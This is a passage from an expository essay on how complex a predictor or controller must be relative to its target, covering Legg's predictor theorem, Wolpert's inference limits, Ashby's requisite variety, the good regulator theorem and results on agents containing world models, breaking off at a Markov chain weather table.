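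Legg's targets are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and outputs a guess at the next one. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, so one predictor counts as simpler than another only if a shorter program can do its job. A predictor p learns to predict a sequence x_1 x_2 x_3 … if it makes no errors after some finite point:

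there is an m such that p(x_1…x_n) = x_(n+1) for every n ≥ m

That point may come after a billion errors, and the user has no way of knowing that it has passed. A predictor that doesn't learn a sequence in this sense keeps making errors forever.

### One target

A predictor for a single sequence never has to be much more complex than the sequence. If a program q generates the sequence, the predictor can count the bits it has seen, run q until it produces one more bit than that, and output the last bit. This predictor is longer than q by only a small fixed amount.

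A predictor can also be far simpler than its target. One that always predicts 0 learns a long random string followed by 0s, but that target becomes trivial once the random part ends. In another of Legg's examples, a random string that repeats forever, the target stays complex. If the string has a million bits, the sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, as does the remainder from any later point.

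One short program nevertheless learns this sequence and every other repeating one. It finds the shortest period that fits all the bits so far and guesses that the next bit will fit it too. Each wrong guess after the first rules out a period. The program never rules out the true period, so it makes at most a million errors.

The short program gets the million bits from the target instead of containing them. It still needs working memory to store them, which Legg's measure of complexity does not count. An agent with a short program and a small memory could not use this method.

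### A simple sequence that defeats any given predictor

No predictor learns every computable sequence. To build a sequence that defeats a given predictor p, run p and always write down the opposite of its guess:

x_(n+1) = 1 − p(x_1…x_n)

The predictor p is then wrong at every step. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a short instruction to flip its guesses, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a constant that is the same for all predictors.

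One trivial rule guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit. A sequence that makes every guess wrong must begin with 1. The rule then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and so on, which gives 101010… Another trivial rule guesses 1 first and then the opposite of the last bit, and it predicts this sequence without error. The sequence that makes all of the second rule's guesses wrong is 000000…, which the first rule predicts perfectly.

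One remedy would be to run both rules and follow whichever has made fewer errors so far, using "repeat" when they are tied. This combined predictor learns both 101010… and 000000…, but it gets every bit wrong on the sequence made by flipping each of its guesses. That sequence is 11001100…, which repeats the same four bits forever, and each of the original rules gets half of its bits wrong. A predictor that looks for repeating patterns would learn this sequence too, but some other sequence would defeat that predictor.

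The construction works because the program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the predictor, which most targets don't. The gas in the container, for example, doesn't run the calculator's program and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The existence of a sequence that defeats the predictor is therefore no reason to expect a particular target to defeat it.

Random guessing does not solve the problem. Suppose a predictor repeats the last bit with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses the opposite. The program that generates the sequence can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one, so the predictor is right only one time in ten. If the probabilities are hard to calculate, the program can estimate them to any accuracy by simulating the predictor for longer. A predictor that tosses a fair coin is right about half the time, and no randomised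 predictor does noticeably better on the sequence built to defeat it.

Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with an earlier result of this sort about probability forecasts. Every system that makes such forecasts is miscalibrated on some sequences. For example, it might rain on only half of the days for which the system gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

### The complexity needed for every target

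Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Some sequence defeats it, and that sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. But the defeating sequence must also be more complex than n, since otherwise p would have learned it. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

This is Legg's main theorem. If c were 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would need a program of more than 9,900 bits.

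A predictor of about that size exists. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length n or less, and h of them produce bits forever. The predictor has h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the data and outputs that program's next bit.

Programs that eventually stop producing bits may cause errors early on, but for large enough k they never reach k + 1 bits. The other h programs either generate the target or eventually output a bit that doesn't match the data, so from some point on the predictor makes no errors. Without h, the predictor could not determine how long to wait, because no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never produce another bit. Most of the predictor's length is the encoding of h, which takes about 10,028 bits for n = 10,000. The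 rest of the program adds a constant.

So a modeller that must predict every target up to some level of complexity has to be about that complex itself. This supports Hayek's claim about versatility, but not the exponential gap between classifier and object that his counting suggested. The predictor handles an enormous number of sequences but is only slightly more complex than the most complex of them.

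Legg shows that a versatile predictor needs a long program because some sequences take an extremely long time to generate, not because there are many kinds of pattern to recognise. This reason for the bound also differs from the one Hayek had in mind.

A sequence is fast here if some program produces its first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. One fixed, short predictor learns every fast sequence, however complex. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps and discards any that doesn't output those n bits and at least one more. It then predicts the next bit given by the first remaining program in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the remaining programs include one that generates the target, and any wrong programs ahead of it are eventually discarded.

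The limit is very loose. It allows about 10^30 steps for the first 100 bits, and the same proof works with limits that grow much faster, such as 2^(2^n). Any sequence that someone could generate in practice would count as fast. The short predictor needs a great deal of computing time to cover so many sequences. To guess the bit after the first hundred, it could have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or roughly 6 × 10^60 steps in total.

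Some single targets need a complex predictor. Legg proves that for every n, some sequence of complexity about n can't be learned by any predictor with a program shorter than n. The proof extends the two-rule example to all predictors shorter than n. If a sequence always contradicts whichever of these predictors has made the fewest errors so far, the lowest error count keeps rising, so they all make infinitely many errors. But the sequences that need a complex predictor must be extremely slow to generate, because the short predictor learns all the fast ones.

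A modeller with unlimited time could therefore learn practically any target that anyone could produce, even with a very short program. Real modellers have limited time. Legg notes that the main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, because defeating a quick predictor by flipping each of its guesses takes little longer than generating the guesses themselves.

### A guarantee that nobody can prove

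Legg shows that for large n, no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist. If a formal system of mathematics proves no false statements of this kind, a short program could search its proofs for one showing that some particular predictor learns all these sequences, and then print that predictor.

The search program needs only the axioms, a procedure for listing proofs and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the search succeeded, the predictor it printed would have a complexity of at most a constant plus about log₂ n. But by the main theorem, the predictor's complexity must be nearly n. For large enough n these cannot both be true, so the search never succeeds and the proof doesn't exist. Legg estimates that with reasonable choices of formal system this happens once n is around 1,000.

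For n = 10,000, there are about 2^10,001 numbers that could be h. Exactly one is correct, but by Legg's estimate nobody could prove which one. A predictor that happened to have the right number built in would work, but its builder would have no proof that it did.

Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. This is reasonable for predictors meant to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but mathematics can still establish a great deal about less ambitious ones. For example, the argument about fast sequences proves that a particular short predictor learns an enormous class of targets. The incompleteness result does not limit an engineer who needs to predict only those targets.

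### Universal predictors with weaker requirements

The flipping argument applies only if a program can compute the predictor's guesses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that rapidly learns to make optimal predictions for any computable sequence. The argument does not apply to his method, but only because no program can carry it out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published a similar argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out general rules for learning from experience.

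*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) concludes that Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine still stands, although Solomonoff's work had seemed to revive the idea. The later chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Solomonoff's method as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements of computability, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

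*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that Putnam's argument applies to any computable approximation users could settle for, since the approximation is itself a computable predictor.

Another option is to let the predictor decline to answer. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, define a law of nature as a list of forbidden sequences of observations that some program can print item by item. A prediction system is a numbered series of such laws. A user willing to tolerate N errors consults the first N laws and predicts 1 if they forbid 0 but not 1. Each error breaks at least one law, and a broken law makes no further predictions, so there can be at most N errors.

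They then build a universal system by interleaving the laws of all the others. The first system's laws go in every second place, the second system's in every fourth and the third system's in every eighth. A user who would accept ten errors from the third system can get predictions at least as precise from the universal system by accepting up to 83 errors.

This universal system has a fixed program and competes with every other system of its kind, but it gives the user less than Legg's predictors would, because it may decline to predict. The user may also never find out whether it will decline, because printing forbidden series one at a time never establishes that a particular series is not on the list.

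### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Legg's predictors are programs separate from their targets. The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits for anything that predicts, observes or remembers the world while being part of it. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) begins with the set U of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history determines the question someone asks at nine o'clock, the answer they reach at eleven and the state of the sky at noon, so each of these is a function on U.

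An inference device is a pair of such functions, X and Y. The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including the question it is to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

in every history with X = x, Y is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ

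Wolpert calls this weak inference. A later paper, Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, includes an example with only three possible histories. Written as a weather forecast, it looks like this:

| History | Question at nine | Answer at eleven | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
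| c | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

Every answer is correct, so the device infers the state of the sky. But there is no history in which someone asks "Will it be cloudy?" and the sky turns out to be cloudy, so the device could be right by always answering "no" to that question. Under Wolpert's definition, even answers that are right by accident count as inference. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because the devices fail even this very easy standard.

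His first theorem is that every device fails to infer something, and his example is the device's own answer. A device asked "Will your answer be yes?" is correct whether it says yes or no, but if it is asked "Will your answer be no?", both answers are wrong, however it is set up.

The same difficulty can arise with a question about the physical future. Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same one. The states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the device is answering yes then lead to a corresponding set of states at noon. At nine, someone asks the device whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. If the device answers yes at eleven, the universe will be in the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside it, so both answers are wrong.

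Wolpert's proof holds in a universe with finitely many states, for a device that can compute things no ordinary computer can, and even if someone has written the correct answer into the device's program. It doesn't depend on chaos, quantum randomness or any limit on computing power. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, often called his demon, that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee everything. Wolpert's argument rules out such a demon inside even a perfectly regular universe, but, as the account in Scientific American makes clear, the result applies only to a demon that is part of the universe.

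One could design a second demon for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them. This fails as the combined predictor did, because the two demons and their overseer together form another device.

The theorem can apply even to a device that has a complete description of its own workings, because giving an answer changes whether that answer is correct. Wolpert describes some of the proofs as almost trivial and says the interest lies in their implications.

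He also rejects the stronger claim that no prediction can account for its own effect on the people who hear it. Engineers handle such effects with adaptive control, where a controller adjusts to the system as it runs. For example, if drivers change their routes after hearing a traffic forecast, the forecaster can look for a figure that will be right once they have heard it. The theorem depends on questions for which no such figure exists.

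### Two devices that predict each other

A second device may be able to infer exactly what the first cannot. Wolpert proves that, for any quantity that varies from one history to another, there is a device that infers it. However, a device here is only a pair of functions, and it might be impossible to build. A problem arises when each of two devices has to infer the other.

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert's second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Suppose that Alice and Bob could, and write yes as 1 and no as −1. Bob would need a setup in which his answer always matched Alice's, for the question "Is Alice answering yes?" Alice would need one in which her answer was always the opposite of Bob's, for the question "Is Bob answering no?" Because they are distinguishable, some history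 contains both setups, and in that history

Y_Bob = Y_Alice = −Y_Bob

No number that is either 1 or −1 can satisfy this.

Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid in which every square contains a purple particle and a yellow one, each pointing up or down. The purple device chooses a row, the yellow device chooses a column, and each gives the direction of its own particle in the chosen square as its answer. To infer the yellow device, the purple device needs one row in which the two particles agree in every square and another in which they disagree in every square. But every column crosses both rows, so the yellow device has no column it could use to infer the purple one.

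Prediction in one direction is still possible, even between equals. Wolpert proves that a device can infer a distinguishable copy of itself, where a copy is a device whose setups allow the same possible answers. So at least in this weak sense, a modeller need not be more complex than its target.

The result changes if the modeller must be able to emulate its target completely. In what Wolpert calls strong inference, the modeller can bring about any chosen setup of the target and, in the same history, correctly answer either "Is the target's answer yes?" or "Is the target's answer no?" It therefore needs at least two setups for each of the target's. A device with finitely many setups cannot strongly infer a copy of itself, and no two devices of any size can strongly infer each other.

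This is the kind of comparison Hayek wanted, with both sides measured in the same unit. It shows that a finite device must be larger than its target to emulate everything the target could do, but doubling the number of setups adds only one bit.

Wolpert's limits on mutual inference also weaken when the devices' setups are not fully independent. Three devices can infer one another in a ring, with the first inferring the second, the second the third, and the third the first. This is possible even if each pair is distinguishable, as long as at least one combination of the three setups cannot occur.

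Devices can do even more if occasional errors are allowed. Wolpert describes two distinguishable devices that can both infer each other with scores as close to 1 as one likes, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is possible because the setups that put them in conflict rarely occur together. In a version where such conflicts arise in 4 per cent of histories, each device scores about 0.98. But if each device has two setups and an independent fair coin toss decides which one it uses, the product of their scores cannot exceed 1/4. Both can score 1/2, for instance, by always being right about one of the two questions and guessing at the other.

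How often such conflicts happen in practice depends on what the devices are for. They may hardly ever arise between two weather services, but a player in a game can have good reason to do the opposite of whatever the other player predicts.

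## How much of a system a controller has to represent

Even a controller as simple as the relief valve on the gas container has to meet a minimum requirement, which W. Ross Ashby worked out in the 1950s and called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number.

### The law of requisite variety

Suppose trains arrive equally often on eight parallel tracks and a signaller has a single lever. With the lever up, every train leaves on the track it came in on. With the lever down, every train leaves on the other track in its pair: 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, or 4 and 8. The signaller wants the trains to leave on as few different tracks as possible.

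If she pulls the lever down only for trains arriving on tracks 5 to 8, every train leaves on one of tracks 1 to 4. She can't use fewer outgoing tracks, because each lever position sends trains from different incoming tracks to different outgoing tracks. With two positions, an outgoing track can receive trains from at most two incoming tracks, so eight incoming tracks need at least 8/2 = 4 outgoing ones.

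Ashby's law is the general version. It assumes that, under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A controller with R possible responses to D possible disturbances then leaves at least D/R different outcomes. In bits, with D, R and Z now standing for the disturbance, the response and the outcome,

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The first step holds because knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. The second uses Ashby's assumption that, under a fixed response, each outcome can come from only one disturbance. Eight equally likely tracks have an entropy of 3 bits and two lever positions have at most 1, so the outcome has at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely tracks.

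Because of the term I(D;R), extra responses don't help a controller that cannot tell the disturbances apart. A signaller with eight responses who could see only whether a train was on an odd or even track would remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty, by the data-processing inequality. To bring every train out on track 1, she needs 3 bits of information about where it is and 3 bits of response.

Three junctions in a row could provide the 3 bits of response. The first can swap tracks four apart, the second can swap tracks two apart, and the third can swap neighbouring tracks, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A controller with only two actions at a time can therefore handle a great deal of variety if it has time to act repeatedly.

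A controller needs to respond only to variety that affects the outcome it controls. The trains also differ in colour, length and number of passengers, but the signaller doesn't need to respond to those differences. If tracks 1 to 4 all lead to the same platform, and the only aim is to reach that platform, one lever is enough. The gas has a huge number of states, but the valve has to respond only to whether the pressure is above the set level.

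Ashby's law assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes when the response stays the same, which is not always true. A fixed roof, for example, keeps the floor dry whichever direction the rain comes from. Applying the law to a real controller therefore requires first checking how much of the variety in disturbances passive features like a roof have already removed.

### The good regulator theorem

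Ashby's law sets a minimum for what a controller must be able to sense and do, but it doesn't settle whether the controller needs a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that it does, although engineers had treated building a model as one option among several. They also hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", since their proof would imply that a brain that regulates its surroundings successfully and efficiently must form models of them.

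Their proof uses three sets of events: S in the system, R in the regulator (their word for a controller) and Z for the outcomes. A fixed rule ψ determines the outcome from the regulator's response and the system's event, so z = ψ(r, s). The system's events have fixed probabilities, and the regulator is defined by the probability of each response given each system event. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible.

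The main step in the proof is a lemma that a successful regulator never lets chance decide between two outcomes for the same event in the system. If it did, one of the two outcomes would be at least as likely overall as the other, and always choosing that one would make the probabilities more uneven, which lowers the entropy. For example, suppose the signaller with one lever tosses a coin for trains on track 5 and follows her usual rule for the rest. Half of the trains from track 5 then leave on track 5 instead of track 1, and the entropy of the outcome rises from 2 bits to about 2.2.

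A successful regulator can still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each event in the system has exactly one response, so

r = h(s)

for some mapping h. This is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest of the best regulators is a model of the system, because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

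Their summary calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests a one-to-one match, but the proof gives only a mapping, which can assign the same action to several states. Later in the paper they write "homo- or isomorphism", and a homomorphism may lose information. The signaller's mapping sends four tracks to "up" and four to "down", so the lever's position gives only 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify which track the train came from. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping could even be constant, with the same action for every state. A lever fixed in one position would then count as a model of the railway whenever moving it made no difference.

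Conant and Ashby also use an odd measure of success. They begin with a set of good outcomes, such as the shot hitting the pheasant, but then replace it with low entropy in the outcomes. A signaller who sends every train to track 7 reduces the entropy to zero, so by this measure she is a perfect regulator even if the bridge on track 7 has collapsed.

The mathematician John Baez got stuck reading the paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its assumptions or conclusion. He instead proved his own version of what he guessed was its core. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He mainly objects that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state. A regulator that can already observe the state doesn't need to reconstruct it, so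 a response that depends on the state isn't evidence of a model in the ordinary sense.

These criticisms seem right to methodologists and engineers only if a "model" is something one could use to answer further questions, which is how Minsky and most other people use the word. In that sense of "model", the theorem sets no minimum for the controller's complexity. It does show that a controller that observes the system's state needs no randomness and never needs more distinct responses than the system has states.

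### Storing information for a later task

Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator a memory and several possible games to play. In his version, the regulator first makes an observation X and stores some information about it, M. It then receives a second input Y, which in effect identifies the game it is playing, and chooses its response using only M and Y. The payoff depends on the response, the game and the state S of the system. The regulator has to get the highest expected payoff while storing as little information as possible.

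His extra condition is that whenever two observations X and X′ lead to different probabilities for the states of the system, the best response after X differs from the best response after X′ in at least one of the games. Under this condition, M must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities P(S|X), which is everything the observation revealed about the system.

The proof has two halves. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, the same responses are best for both in every game, so a regulator with the smallest possible memory stores the same thing for both. If they give different probabilities, the best responses differ in some game, and the regulator can't respond differently unless it has stored different things. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy. The second half doesn't need the limit on memory, so a regulator with extra memory could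 store more than P(S|X) but not less.

A card game shows how the requirement grows. Someone looks at a card from a 52-card pack, writes a note, and must later answer a question using only the note. If the question will always be about the colour, the note needs only 1 bit, but if it may be about the exact card, the note needs log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. If the person only glimpsed the card and may have to bet on it at any odds, the note has to record the probability of each card, given the glimpse.

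This is a proper sense of "model", but the result depends on the player being perfect. A player who could accept a few wrong answers might need only a shorter note. The result also doesn't cover a controller with one fixed job, for which the colour may be all that matters.

Many systems in artificial life research perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. In response, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which the model comes from an observer. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. This holds whether the agent regulates its environment or its own internal state.

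Virgo and colleagues explain the apparent counterexamples by noting that the model may be trivial. An observer could consistently describe the relief valve as "believing" that the pressure is high whenever the valve is open, using only two possible beliefs. The theorem therefore covers far more systems than Conant and Ashby's does, but it gives no reason to think that a successful controller must be complex.

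### Controllers that sense only the error

A room thermostat measures the temperature it controls, not the weather, open windows or the number of guests. Conant and Ashby regarded this kind of regulation as primitive, because an error has to occur before the controller can respond to it. In their example, a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold early enough that its blood gets warmer with no initial fall in temperature. Conant and Ashby argue that a controller that learns of disturbances only through the error can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero.

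With a steady or regular disturbance, though, such a controller can eventually bring the error to zero, if it contains the right kind of part. Control theorists call this the internal model principle. Take a car's cruise control on a long, even slope. Let e be the target speed minus the actual speed, d the deceleration caused by the slope and u the acceleration from the engine, so that (ignoring air resistance) the speed changes at the rate u − d. If the controller simply sets u = Ke, the speed settles where Ke = d, which leaves an error of

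e = d/K

With d = 0.5 metres per second squared and K = 0.25 per second, the car stays 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h) too slow for as long as the slope lasts.

The controller can also store a number m that grows while the car is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast, and use u = Ke + m. The speed can settle only when m stops changing, which requires e = 0. Then m = d, the pull of the slope, although the car has no sensor for slopes.

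The controller needs something like m because it must keep producing exactly the acceleration that cancels the disturbance, even once the error is zero and provides no information. It must therefore generate that signal itself. For a constant slope, one stored number is enough. For evenly spaced hills that push the car back and forth like a sine wave, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency, which takes two numbers.

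The principle thus requires a model of how the disturbance changes over time, and not of the road, the engine or the weather. It also applies only to exact cancellation. With K = 25 and no stored number at all, the error on the same slope would be 0.02 metres per second, which few drivers would notice. (In a real car, so strong a response combined with a delay could make the speed oscillate.)

A more abstract version of the principle describes when a controller can keep in step with the outside world while running by itself. Let α(x) be the world's next state after x, and let γ(x) be the state the controller is in when the world is in state x. If γ(x) is always enough to determine γ(α(x)), then there is exactly one rule α_C for the controller with

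α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

For example, a controller that tracks someone walking along numbered paving stones might have two states, "odd" and "even", and switch between them at each step. It stays correct however long the street is, but doesn't record how far the person has walked. A controller that tracks the world in this way has to be a full copy of it only if no two starting states of the world would produce the same sequence of controller states.

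### Agents with many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense. Richens and colleagues prove that such agents must still learn about the world if they have to achieve a wide enough variety of goals that take several steps.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its next action for every goal and history. The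 only assumption about the agent's competence is that, for each goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The proof extracts the probability P from the agent's choices. Suppose that a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.2, and that the door shuts again after each press. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability lets the robot turn left first, and succeed if the door opens on at most 19 of the next 100 presses, or turn right first, and succeed if it opens on more than 19. The robot cannot influence how often a press opens the door, so it does best by choosing the likelier result. "At most 19" has a probability of 0.46, so the robot should turn right. If the experimenter raises the threshold from 19 to 20, "at most 20" has a probability of 0.56, so the robot should turn left.

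The experimenter tries each number in turn, finds that the robot switches at 20, and estimates the probability as 20/100 = 0.2. This works even if the robot is imperfect. A robot with δ = 0.1 also has to switch at 20, because in both of these choices the worse option is less than 90 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one.

In general, the estimate P̂ that the experimenter gets from the policy satisfies

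|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A hundred presses correspond to a depth of 201, because each press takes two steps and the first turn takes one. With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.042. This bound is cautious, since the estimate for the door was exact. The probability could be estimated just as accurately from an agent guaranteed to achieve only 1 per cent of the best possible success rate, if that guarantee covered goals with 9,000 presses.

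The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand presses, the bound on the error at a depth of 201 would be about 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore save memory by leaving out some rare transitions and still meet the standard, though rare events sometimes have serious consequences.

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at reaching desired states in the next step, its policy puts no limits on any of the transition probabilities. The agent must know which action is best for each goal, but it doesn't need to know whether that action works nine times in ten or one time in ten. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were.

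### Testing and extending the result

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With questions of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

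The agents in this experiment already contained an explicit model, which they learned from the random steps and used for planning. The experiment shows that someone can recover a model from an agent's behaviour alone, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one. Going from depth 100 to depth 600 reduced the error of the most experienced agents only from 0.032 to 0.031, presumably because at depth 100 the method was already recovering the agents' own models almost exactly, including their mistakes.

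The theorem also concerns only what information the policy contains. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses this information for planning, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Their proof assumes an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that do, but only if δ is below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right succeeds half the time whatever the door does, so it reaches at least half the best possible success rate without revealing anything about the door. Below that threshold, the door's probability can still be estimated, but less precisely. With 100 presses and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.042 to about 0.066.

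Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences, and that the result still holds for agents that cannot see the full state. Surprisingly, this includes even an agent to which all states look the same. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful could achieve them perfectly without any knowledge of the underlying world. The proof also assumes no time limit, which lets the agent reach any state by moving at random, and Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold with a penalty for slowness.

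Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* instead examines what such an agent must know about its own future observations. It finds that if the environment can be reset so that the same history can recur, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. This requirement suits a simpler agent better, because the agent doesn't need to know about differences it could never observe.

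### How the requirement grows with the range of tasks

| Result | Tasks | What the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Law of requisite variety | Limit one outcome against a given set of disturbances | Enough responses, and enough information to choose between them |
| Good regulator theorem | Minimise the entropy of one outcome, with the system in full view | One response for each state, possibly the same for all |
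| Internal model principle | Cancel every disturbance of one kind exactly, by sensing only the error | A part that can generate that kind of disturbance |
| Wentworth's version | Play any of a rich set of games perfectly, from memory | Everything the observation revealed about the system |
| Theorem of Richens and colleagues | Achieve many different goals with many steps | Approximate probabilities for every transition the goals test |

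The last result also gives a lower limit on the agent's complexity, much as Legg's theorem does for predictors. The extraction method is a fixed program that takes the agent's policy as input and prints an approximate table of transition probabilities. If a very short program could produce the policy, combining it with the extraction program would give a short program for the table. So the policy's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much lower than that of the simplest table within the error bound.

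That limit can be far below the size of the environment. A model of a building with 1,000 identical doors needs one probability and a rule that applies it to every door. The environment in the experiment, by contrast, had up to 500 non-zero probabilities, with no pattern that would allow them to be compressed. The proof also tests one transition at a time, so an agent whose goals never involve a certain door doesn't need to know how often it opens.

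An agent may need more than this table of transition probabilities if the environment itself can change. Richens and a co-author proved earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. The transition probabilities don't always contain this information. If two quantities change together at each step, the table could be the same whether the first affects the second or the second affects the first, and an agent can pursue its goals perfectly without knowing which.

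The size of the table also depends on how detailed the agent's goals are. An agent that heats Simon's building can ignore the temperatures of individual cubicles if its goals concern only the rooms, provided that it can predict later room temperatures from the current ones and the heat it supplies.

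## Which details can be dropped at no cost

Room temperatures summarise Simon's building well, but other summaries of the same size may be much worse, so a modeller has to consider which bits it discards as well as how many.

### An eight-step counter

A counter that repeatedly runs from 0 to 7 has eight positions, so recording its position takes 3 bits. A modeller with room for only 1 bit could record whether the number is odd or even, or whether it is below 4. Each summary divides the positions into two groups of four, so it keeps 1 bit of information about the position and discards the other 2.

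Someone who knows that the counter is at an even number can say whether it will be odd or even at any later step, however far ahead. Someone who knows only that it is below four can't be sure even about the next step. The counter is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it will still be below four after the next step unless it is at 3. The best guess is always "no change", which is wrong on 2 of every 8 steps, from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 0. The remaining uncertainty is

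¾ log₂ (4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits a step

The present value therefore removes only 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the next one, whereas with "odd or even" it removes the whole bit.

The difference comes from how carrying works in binary, where the counter runs from 000 to 111. The last digit shows whether the number is odd or even, and the first shows whether it is below four. Carries move from right to left, so the last digit changes at every step, whatever the others are, but the first changes only when both of the others are 1. Predicting the first digit therefore takes all three digits.

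A modeller that sees only whether the number is below four can still predict the next value by remembering earlier ones. The last four values differ at each of the eight positions, so they determine the next one. Three are not enough, because if all three were "below four", the counter could be at 2 or 3. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, study summaries like this one, which become predictable from their last k values. But a modeller that remembers the last four values is again tracking all eight positions, so it needs 3 bits to predict 1 bit perfectly.

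### Closed summaries

"Odd or even" is a closed summary, like the room temperatures and unlike "below four", because its current value predicts its next value as well as the full state would.

The formal condition applies to a Markov chain, a system in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. Divide the states into groups Y_1, …, Y_r, and let p(Y_j|x) be the probability of moving from state x to any state in group Y_j. The chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups Y_i and Y_j,

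p(Y_j|x) = p(Y_j|x′) for all x and x′ in Y_i

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates a theorem by the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell showing that this condition is necessary and sufficient. The group "below four" fails it because the probability of leaving is 0 from positions 0, 1 and 2 but 1 from position 3.

Kemeny and Snell's best-known example is the weather in the Land of Oz:

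| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

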